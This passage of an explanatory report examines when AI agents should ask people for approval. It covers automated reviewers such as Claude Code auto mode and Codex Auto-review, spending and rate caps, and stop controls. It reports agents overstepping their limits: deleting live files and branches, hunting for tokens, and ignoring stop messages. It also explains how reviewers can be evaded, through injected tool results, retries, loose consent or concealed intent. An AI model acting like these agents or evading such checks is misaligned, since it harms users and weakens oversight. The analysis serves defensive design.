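Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects radiologists and airport screeners and has been hard to reduce. Caruso and colleagues describe a promising result from short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether each answer was right. When targets became rare again, people were still more willing to report them. A company might plant fake dangerous requests to measure how many its reviewers catch. This could also help keep the catch rate up, though that is a guess, because reading a command differs from searching a picture.

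These effects add a cost to the right-hand side of the rule. Suppose that 50 prompts cause the catch rate to fall evenly from 17% to 5%. Each prompt then lowers it by 0.24 percentage points. If the user will later have to judge 20 deletions like the one above, each with an expected loss of $100, one more trivial prompt adds about $4.80 to the expected loss from those deletions, which is more than the cost of the reviewer's time.

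Whoever adds an unnecessary prompt usually doesn't suffer the harm it causes. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes every such prompt as a negative externality, meaning that it harms everyone else who needs the same person's attention. A developer may add a confirmation because it is easy to add and offers some protection from blame, but the harm occurs when the user clicks through another tool's warning.

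### When work can be redone

The rule treats each action separately, but many tasks consist of a long series of steps that matter only for the final result. The question then is where to put a few checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including travel planning and editing images. Most followed the same pattern:

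1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, the user goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step on.

If an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of 10 and each step takes 20 seconds, a check at the end means redoing nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. A check after step 5 reduces this to four steps, or 80 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 9, the check after step 5 finds nothing and only adds time.

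Zhou and colleagues' model chooses the checks that minimize the total expected time, including the time the user spends waiting for the agent. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P·V(j) + Σ q(m)·[t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + V(m − 1)]

P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right. q(m) is the probability that the first mistake is at step m, and the sum runs over all the steps where that could happen. V(k) is the expected time to finish from step k if all later checks are in the best places. There is always a check at the end, so an algorithm can start there and work backwards to find the best next check from every earlier point.

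The researchers tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the model's intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

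These savings would probably be smaller with a reliable agent, because six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. Participants also compared the model's checks only with a single check at the end. The experiment therefore shows that intermediate checks can help, but not that people need this model to place them.

The model doesn't apply when the agent can't redo its work. It measures a mistake by the time needed to find and repeat the faulty steps, so sending money to the wrong account would count as 20 seconds of lost work. The user also checks steps only after they happen, so even checking every step would be too late to stop a payment. And in the model the user never misses a mistake, although in five of the 40 trials with the first eight people, the participant failed to identify one.

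Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time isn't the only thing to consider and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions as future work. For now, their method suits work that an agent can prepare before it takes effect. It could set the timing of checks while an agent fills a shopping basket or edits code on a branch, and the rule for one action could then determine whether somebody should review the purchase or the merge.

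### The value of waiting

When an action can't be undone, a further reason to wait is that people may later learn something that would have changed their decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this argument for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Land left alone this year can still be built on next year, when people may know more about what it is worth. Once someone has built on it, learning more can't reverse the decision.

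Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short derivation with two periods. Let B(0) and B(1) be the second-period benefits of preserving the land and of developing it. Both are uncertain now but will be known by the start of the second period. Someone who waits can choose the better one after learning which it is, and so expects E[max(B(0), B(1))]. Someone who settles the matter now has to choose the option that is better on average, and so expects max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]). The difference,

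E[max(B(0), B(1))] − max(E[B(0)], E[B(1)]),

is never negative. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

Suppose an agent could save $100 in storage by deleting an old archive, but there is a 1% chance that somebody still needs it, in which case losing it would cost $8,000. Deleting it now is worth $100 − $80 = $20 on average, so an agent that considered only that average would delete it. If the archive's owner can say tomorrow whether anyone needs it, the agent can wait and delete it only if nobody does, which is worth 99% × $100 = $99 on average. The owner's answer is therefore worth $99 − $20 = $79. If the delay costs $2, asking first is worth $77 more than deleting now.

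The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for waiting to have this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. An approval gate can easily fail to meet the third condition. If the request goes to somebody who has never heard of the archive, the agent waits and learns nothing. Waiting also gains less if an operator can restore the archive from a backup with little effort. And where delay is itself irreversible, as with a missed filing deadline, the argument no longer favors waiting by default.

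Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same comparison to an agent's questions. Their agent estimates how much better its decision would be, on average, after hearing the answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In one test, it had to identify either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a disease, for a reward of 10. It asked more questions about the disease, continuing for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of the 20 conditions tested.

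### The difficulty of filling in the numbers

The worked examples assume numbers that companies rarely have. The chance that an action is harmful is especially hard to estimate when harm is rare. Even if each deletion had a 0.2% chance of being harmful, a thousand in a row would all be harmless about 13.5% of the time, so a clean record of that length doesn't rule out that level of risk. Past behavior is an even worse guide to the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker chooses when to strike. It is often easier to judge whether p, the chance of harm, is above or below the point at which asking becomes worthwhile, which was about 0.07% in the first example.

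A company's past incidents can also mislead it about the average loss. Suppose 99% of harmful deletions cost $1,000 and 1% cost $5 million. The average is about $51,000, but a company that has had 50 such incidents has a 60% chance of never having seen an expensive one. If it hasn't, it would probably put the loss at $1,000 and conclude that a review with a 17% catch rate is worth 34 cents. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss should give that loss even more weight than it has in the average.

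The person whom the agent asks may also have little at stake. When PocketOS lost its database, much of the harm fell on rental firms and their customers, who would not have seen a prompt on a programmer's screen. If a harmful deletion costs $50,000 but only $1,000 of that falls on the programmer, a careful review is worth $17 in total but only 34 cents to the programmer, who has to spend $4 of time on it. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds a similar gap in land use, where private investors who don't bear the environmental cost invest more than is best for society. A company can narrow the gap by sending the request to whoever owns the data, or by having the people who would bear the loss set the rule.

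### Four rules for when to ask

Since nobody can work out six numbers for every tool call, a harness needs simpler rules. Most use one or more of the following:

| Basis | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | Ask before any regulatory filing | Actions whose typical loss is known to be large | One type can include trivial and disastrous actions |
| Amount | Ask before any payment above $5,000 | Payments, where the sum is a fair guide to the loss | An agent can split a payment, and many harms have no price |
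| Reversibility | Ask before anything that nobody can undo | Deletions and disclosures | Many irreversible actions are harmless |
| Confidence | Ask when the model is less than 90% sure | Ambiguous requests | The model may be confidently wrong |

Rules based on **action type** are the easiest to enforce, because software can often read the type from the tool call. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes for financial agents, graded by how hard the action is to undo and how large its consequences are. Drafting a regulatory filing counts as fully reversible, while submitting it is irreversible and has legal effect. The highest class covers creating other agents or giving them credentials, which can multiply the effects of any error. The classes have to be narrow to be useful. Many Claude Code users have written rules that let any Python program run,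 a category so broad that it gives almost no indication of the possible loss.

If p and d stay the same, the cost rule gives a limit on the amount an agent can pay without review. With the earlier numbers, payments above about $17,600 are worth reviewing if the reviewer catches 17% of bad ones. If the reviewer catches only 5%, the limit rises to about $60,000. The limit should apply to a running total, because otherwise an agent could avoid review by making ten payments just below it.

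*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that irreversible actions always require approval. The cost rule doesn't support this for every action. A delivery notice can't be unsent, but if a mistaken one would cost $20 and the other numbers are the same as before, reviewing it prevents less than a cent of harm. A deletion that can be reversed, but only after a day's outage, may deserve review much more. Reversibility is better used to estimate the loss that would remain after any repair. Using reversibility alone may not reduce the number of prompts either. In the replayed runs without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's gate made about as many requests as a rule that covered every write.

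The model's **confidence** is the only one of these signals that reflects how well the agent understands a particular request, but it is unreliable. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77% but succeeded in only 31% of them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents judged their chances less accurately after doing the work than before starting it. An agent that acts only when it is at least 90% confident may therefore be right less than 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that the best threshold changed with the task and the burden of asking.

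Confidence scores can still help to rank actions, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), and training can improve them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for matching its stated confidence to its results. The model became better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but no better at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. This improvement could help a company decide which tasks to supervise, but it is less useful for deciding which tool call to hold.

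An agent should ask more often when its confidence is low, but it should not skip a question about an irreversible action just because it is confident. A company might require approval for every payment above its limit, however confident the agent is, and for any smaller payment that ranks among the tenth the agent is least confident about.

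## Automated reviewers in place of a person

Most rules about when an agent should ask depend on a person to answer. An automated reviewer is a model or program that allows or blocks tool calls in the person's place, so a harness can check every doubtful action without interrupting anyone. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, whose design and first test results Anthropic published in March 2026.

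Anthropic built the reviewer partly because of mishaps in its own use of agents. Its internal log included incidents in which agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended. Anthropic therefore tuned the reviewer mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, though it is also meant to stop actions that result from prompt injection.

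### Which actions reach the reviewer

Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers, and only the last goes to the reviewer:

- **Harmless tools and narrow exceptions.** Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these calls run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one for a code formatter.
- **Edits inside the project folder.** These also run at once, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
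- **Everything else.** This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Auto mode suspends users' broader rules, such as those that let any Python program run, because these rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

The first tier leaves a gap because the ordinary file reader skips review. One action that Anthropic wants auto mode to block is searching configuration files for other tokens after a login error, much as the agent at PocketOS did. But if an agent finds a token with the file reader, the reviewer could not stop it until it made a request using that token.

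### A fast filter and a slower judgement

The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

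The reviewer's instructions are to judge an action by its real effect, whatever the command looks like. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to evaluate the script. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

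The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write that an action is safe or that the user had implicitly approved it, and the reviewer might believe this. The harness also removes the results of tool calls, where prompt injections usually arrive. Suppose a file instructs the agent to send the user's passwords to a web address. The reviewer never reads the file, but if the agent obeys, the reviewer sees a tool call that would send out passwords, which the user never asked for.

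Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen combination leaves out tool results, so if the user never mentioned job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

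Two more checks cover gaps in this design. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain an injection. The reviewer also checks any task the agent hands to a subagent, a second agent working under the first. It does this before the subagent starts, because afterwards the main agent's instruction would look to the reviewer like a request from the user.

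### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and returns control to the person. If Claude Code is running without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so it ends the process.

When blocks are sent back to the agent, a mistaken block usually means only that the agent has to try again. But an agent pursuing a harmful result also gets more than one chance. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, an agent that tried three times would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and most agents probably do change course after a block, but the limit on repeated blocks is still an important part of the design.

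### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic measured how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions and how often it missed harmful ones, both for the first stage alone and for the two together:

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

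The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 of the 10,000 calls from Anthropic's own staff. The second stage cut this to about 40, but it also cleared some harmful actions that the first stage had stopped, and the share of overreaching actions that got through more than doubled.

The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real sessions, but it represents only about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee had refused them or because they were flagged afterward. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to catch.

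Because harmful actions are rare, even a low false block rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful. In 10,000 calls, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistakes. If each block interrupted a person, that person would soon learn to override the reviewer.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the software company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the automated reviewer is useful. It may be, but a count of blocks can't show how many of them were correct.

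### Treating loose consent as permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had authorized the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the branch's history on the server. The reviewer classifies the force-push as destructive but treats the user's request as permission for it. It may also treat approval of one action as covering a later, similar one.

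An approval gate that ties each approval to an exact action avoids this problem because it doesn't have to infer consent from a conversation. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This may be partly because the agent and the reviewer are both Claude models, which may interpret "clean up" the same way.

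By August, Anthropic had added a category of "hard denies", actions the reviewer should never approve, whatever the user seems to have said. Sending code or secrets to an outside party is in this category by default. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to a data leak, but it still has to recognize that an action is a leak.

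### Flagged sessions

In real work, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10. The percentages count harm with a severity score of at least 7, but auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

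Auto mode could still have had more sessions with serious harm overall. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have the higher total whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates.

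Users also chose their own mode, and some chose it according to the risk. One Gusto engineer interviewed by Vorwerck uses auto mode for most work but switches to checking each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions because they offer more opportunities for it. There could also be a bias in the other direction if cautious people prefer manual approval. Only assigning the mode at random would separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of who uses it and for what.

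The grading may also hide some of auto mode's errors. The reviewer's most common mistake is to treat a vague request as permission. If the grading model does the same, it will count some unrequested harm as requested.

The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much more dangerous than manual approval in ordinary use, because the flagging rates would then have to differ greatly. But it can't show that switching a particular user to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

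### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic also paid for or arranged tests by two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the attacks that got through, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

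That overall figure includes attacks that Anthropic had been able to study, so the attacks that Apollo never shared are a better test. Among those, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore extended beyond known examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work. Anthropic gave no new figure in August for ordinary overreach, where the miss rate had been 17%.

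Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, repeating each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission checks switched off, when only 0.09% succeeded, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

The same test is more informative about the equivalent feature in OpenAI's Codex. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automated review, so the reviewer apparently stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked protections that both companies build into theirs. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

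In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published figures are for Claude Code. A reviewer that judges shell commands well may be worse at judging whether to send an email.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that judges requests to leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to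 ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted a person.

The two products differ in what the reviewer sees and when a person takes over. The Codex details are from OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its documentation for users:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | File reads, edits in the project folder, and calls that match narrow rules | Whatever the sandbox and existing rules allow |
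| The reviewer sees | User messages and tool calls | User messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning |
| The agent is stopped after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |

Codex's reviewer can use a tool result to check where a job number came from, but it also reads content that an attacker may have planted and explanations that may be misleading. Hiding both from the reviewer worked better in Anthropic's tests. However, those tests used Anthropic's reviewer, and nobody has published a comparison that changes only whether the reviewer sees them.

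A user who disagrees with a denial in Codex can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account, but can deny the action again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Loose consent is less of a problem here because the user has approved a specific action.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code or sending data out, but 90.2% when the tests also covered deleting and tampering with data. They say most of the missed cases weren't very serious. The 90.3% isn't directly comparable to the 83% that Anthropic's auto mode caught, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

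Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, some of whom had probably approved requests without reading them. In tests meant to break the system, Trębacz and colleagues found that an agent could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is hiding its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

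The April figures describe an older version of the reviewer, because OpenAI has kept changing the system. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) quotes the release note for a 5 August update, which brought "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models". In November, a new version included documentation for command rules that require fresh approval from a person, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

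### Model-based reviewers and fixed rules

Trębacz and colleagues write that auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and a person can read it and predict what it will do. But it can't account for anything its author didn't write into it. For example, pushing code to a company's private repository is routine, but pushing the same code to a public one may be a serious leak. A rule that treats every push the same way either blocks routine work or allows the leak.

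A rule could check where the code is going, but it would need exceptions for code that is meant to be public, and it still couldn't tell whether the user had asked for the push. A model can weigh all of this together, but it won't always get the answer right. Michael and Roesner likewise say that fixed enforcement requires exacting rules, while a model that checks another model is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps adjusting the attempt until one works.

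Companies combine automated reviewers with fixed rules. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before the reviewer sees a call, and engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use these rules to forbid recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Vorwerck reports both cases on Anthropic's site, so they are better evidence of how customers use auto mode than of how well it works. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar mix of technical limits, network policies and review for riskier actions.

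Fixed rules suit actions that software can identify reliably and that a company wants either to forbid or to leave to a person. The model is more useful for the many actions whose risk depends on the circumstances.

### The dispute over delegated approval

Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that oversight exists to stop harmful actions, and that the automated reviewer stops more of them than people do. It says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic's paid testers approved six out of seven dangerous commands. On this view, a person who does that provides little oversight, and replacing them with a better reviewer is an improvement.

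Whether an automated reviewer is an improvement depends on whom it replaces. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action. It was meant for the first group, and for work where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with a typical user, and it became the default for everyone on the affected plans who hadn't chosen another mode. That may well be the right default for most of them, but it doesn't make careful users better off.

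The main objection to automated reviewers is that when a model approves an action, nobody who can be held responsible has decided to allow it, although the user will probably still get the blame. Michael and Roesner criticize automated reviewers for giving users little insight or control, but they don't want constant prompts either. They want rules that users can set with little effort and that ordinary software enforces.

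Some of this criticism applies less to auto mode than to other products. Users can switch auto mode off, print its default rules and add their own, and the policy for Codex's reviewer is public. But users can't change Anthropic's instructions for interpreting consent, which are the same for everyone. A single reviewer can also repeat a mistake in thousands of companies, and the firm that supplies it usually supplies the agent too.

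Supporters of delegated approval can reply that responsibility doesn't require approving every step. The Gusto engineer who checks production work by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the team has a similar principle for merging code, "You land it, you own it". The team tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that somebody has to undo). That target is sensible for code, but both measures count mistakes after they have happened, so it would be a poor way to decide how closely to review payments or deletions that nobody can undo.

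A company can also delegate approval without giving up authority over it. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's Copilot approve pull requests, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default and can be turned on for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the strictest one applies. The system reads the policy from the repository's default branch, so a pull request shouldn't be able to loosen the rules for its own approval. In both cases, a person with the authority to do so has decided which approvals a model may give, which wouldn't be true if the vendor had set them by default.

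Auto mode's reviewer most often fails by misjudging what the user authorized, which suggests that catch rate and authority can't be separated entirely. Clearer authorization would also improve the catch rate. For example, "tidy the description, but don't rewrite the history" leaves the reviewer much less room for error than "clean up the PR".

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally, but a user can follow this advice only if they notice that the work has become high-stakes. The PocketOS deletion happened during a routine task in a test environment, so a user in auto mode would have had no obvious reason to turn it off beforehand. A fixed rule that requires a person to review every deletion of a storage volume would apply whether or not anyone had foreseen the danger.

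## Stop controls and limits for actions no person can review in time

A rule that holds every volume deletion for review works because a person can read each deletion as a single request. Other harm comes from thousands of small actions, none important enough to ask a person to approve, that a program carries out faster than anyone can follow. A person can then only interrupt the program, as experienced Claude Code users do in about 9% of turns.

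If the person overseeing an agent does nothing, an action that needs their approval doesn't happen, but an agent that runs until they interrupt it keeps going.

### The loss of 48,218 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* reports that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The account is detailed and technically plausible, but it comes from only one person.

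The agent was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and that the first 10 of its 11 tasks went well. The last task was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old mirror first. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there.

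The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's Git data. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent noticed and told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

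### What a late interruption costs

Before an interruption can help, a person has to notice the problem and decide to act, and then the stop has to take effect. If the harm builds up at a steady rate r, the loss is roughly

loss ≈ r × (t_notice + t_decide + t_stop)

The script deleted the live files at an average of about 468 a second. Someone who stopped it ten seconds after it reached them would have lost about 4,680 files, and someone who took a minute would have lost about 28,000. A program that paused the script after 100 deletions would have acted in about a fifth of a second.

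The developer had also expected a script to delete a lot of files, so there was little to notice in the first ten seconds. If the pause prompt had shown only that the script had deleted 100 files, the developer might well have chosen to continue, because clearing the mirror meant deleting 7,332. The prompt would also have needed to show where the files really were.

Another option is to set the cap at the number of files the job should delete. A cap of 7,332 would have saved most of the project, but if the script mixed live files and mirror files evenly, about 6,400 of those it deleted before stopping would have been live. Listing the files before deleting any would have been better. A list of 55,550 files for a job that should remove about 7,300 is an obvious warning, and software can compare the two numbers without a person.

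The component that counts deletions also has to be in the file system, or in another layer that handles each deletion separately. The harness probably handled the script as a single tool call, so a limit on tool calls would not have helped.

### Limits that need nobody watching

A cap stops the agent after a set number of actions or a set amount. A **rate limit** slows the agent down, which gives a person more time to react. If the file system had allowed ten deletions a second, someone who stopped the script within ten seconds would have limited the loss to 100 files. But clearing the old mirror would have taken 12 minutes, and with nobody watching, the script would still have deleted everything in about an hour and a half. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes rate limits among its recommended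 runtime controls.

A **spending budget** caps an agent's total spending. The total has to include what the agent has promised to pay as well as what it has already paid. If it includes only completed charges, an agent with a $1,000 budget can place five $300 orders before the supplier charges for any of them, leaving the company owing $1,500.

IMDA's guidance describes a payroll agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3 that has a budget of this kind. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The credential also lists which employee records the agent may use and which expense claims it may accept. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. This description comes from the company itself and includes no figures on how well the system works.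 A cap on the total can't detect every error, since swapping two people's salaries leaves the total the same.

**Delayed execution** can give a person time to stop an action after the agent has issued it, as Railway's 48-hour delay does. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to find out about the pending action, so a 30-second hold on emails doesn't help a user whose agent works overnight.

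**Expiring permissions** limit how long an agent, or whoever has misled it, can use an old authorization. IMDA advises that permissions should generally last only for a set time or session and should not be transferable. If the token Crane created for managing web domains had expired when that job was done, it would no longer have worked when the agent at PocketOS found it. Expiry doesn't limit speed, though, and a permission that lasts an hour is long enough to delete 48,218 files about 35 times over.

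Some products let riskier permissions last longer. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, approval to edit files ends with the session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy requires approval again when it flags a command as suspicious, but for commands that can delete files, it would be safer for approval to end with the session by default.

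### Stopping the agent from outside

A stop control shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email despite several messages telling it to stop. An agent running a long script may not read a message until the script finishes.

An outside control works by taking away what the agent needs in order to act:

1. The gate or proxy stops forwarding the agent's requests, and the operator revokes its credentials so that services refuse requests sent by any other route.
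2. The operator ends the agent's processes, including any scripts and subagents it has started.
3. The system cancels emails, payments and other actions that are still waiting in a queue.
4. Somebody checks for work that the agent left half done.

Credential confinement makes the first step much easier, because the operator has to shut off access in only one place. If the agent has picked up tokens from files, the operator has to find and revoke each one. Some services accept a token until it expires, even if the operator has revoked it, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

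To stop a script from deleting files on the computer where it runs, a control has to end the process or make the folder read-only. Revoking credentials would not have saved the 48,218 files, because a script can delete local files without a token.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving customers from one billing system to another and is stopped after deleting a customer from the old system but before adding them to the new one. The agent can't finish or reverse the move because the operator has just revoked its credentials, so the recovery steps should run in separate software that has its own credentials. Operators should test these steps before an emergency.

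### Two ways a cap can fail

If a cap allows n actions and each can do at most m of harm, the total harm is at most n × m. A company that lets an agent issue 50 refunds a day, of up to $100 each, can lose no more than $5,000 a day in mistaken refunds. This guarantee holds only if the cap counts every action and no action can do more than m of harm.

The count can miss harm that an agent splits into small pieces. If the cap applies to each agent, and one agent starts four subagents that can each issue 50 refunds, the company can lose another $20,000. The agent doesn't have to intend this, since dividing up a long job is a normal way to work. The cap should apply to the account that pays, whichever agent or session makes the request. Some harm can't be added up this way. If an agent discloses a secret over several messages, a daily message limit may only slow the leak.

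A cap on the number of actions offers little protection when a single action can be catastrophic. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis of how Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The agent ran one command that listed three project folders to delete, followed by the user's entire home folder. Even a limit of two commands would have allowed it. Likewise, a limit of 100 emails a day would allow one email that contains everyone's salaries.

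A cap can work better if it counts something closer to the harm. A limit on deleted files would have stopped the command that deleted the home folder. But to stop the deletion at PocketOS, the limit on deleted volumes would have to be zero, which would make it an approval gate. Caps suit harm that grows with the number of actions, but an approval gate is a better fit when a single action can do serious harm.

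### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock exchanges had to deal with fast automated mistakes long before AI agents. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers with direct access to the markets. Their controls must be reasonably designed to prevent three kinds of order from being entered:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, counting everything together
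- erroneous orders that exceed limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The limits on single orders address the catastrophic action, and the combined limits address harm split into small pieces.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule took effect. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

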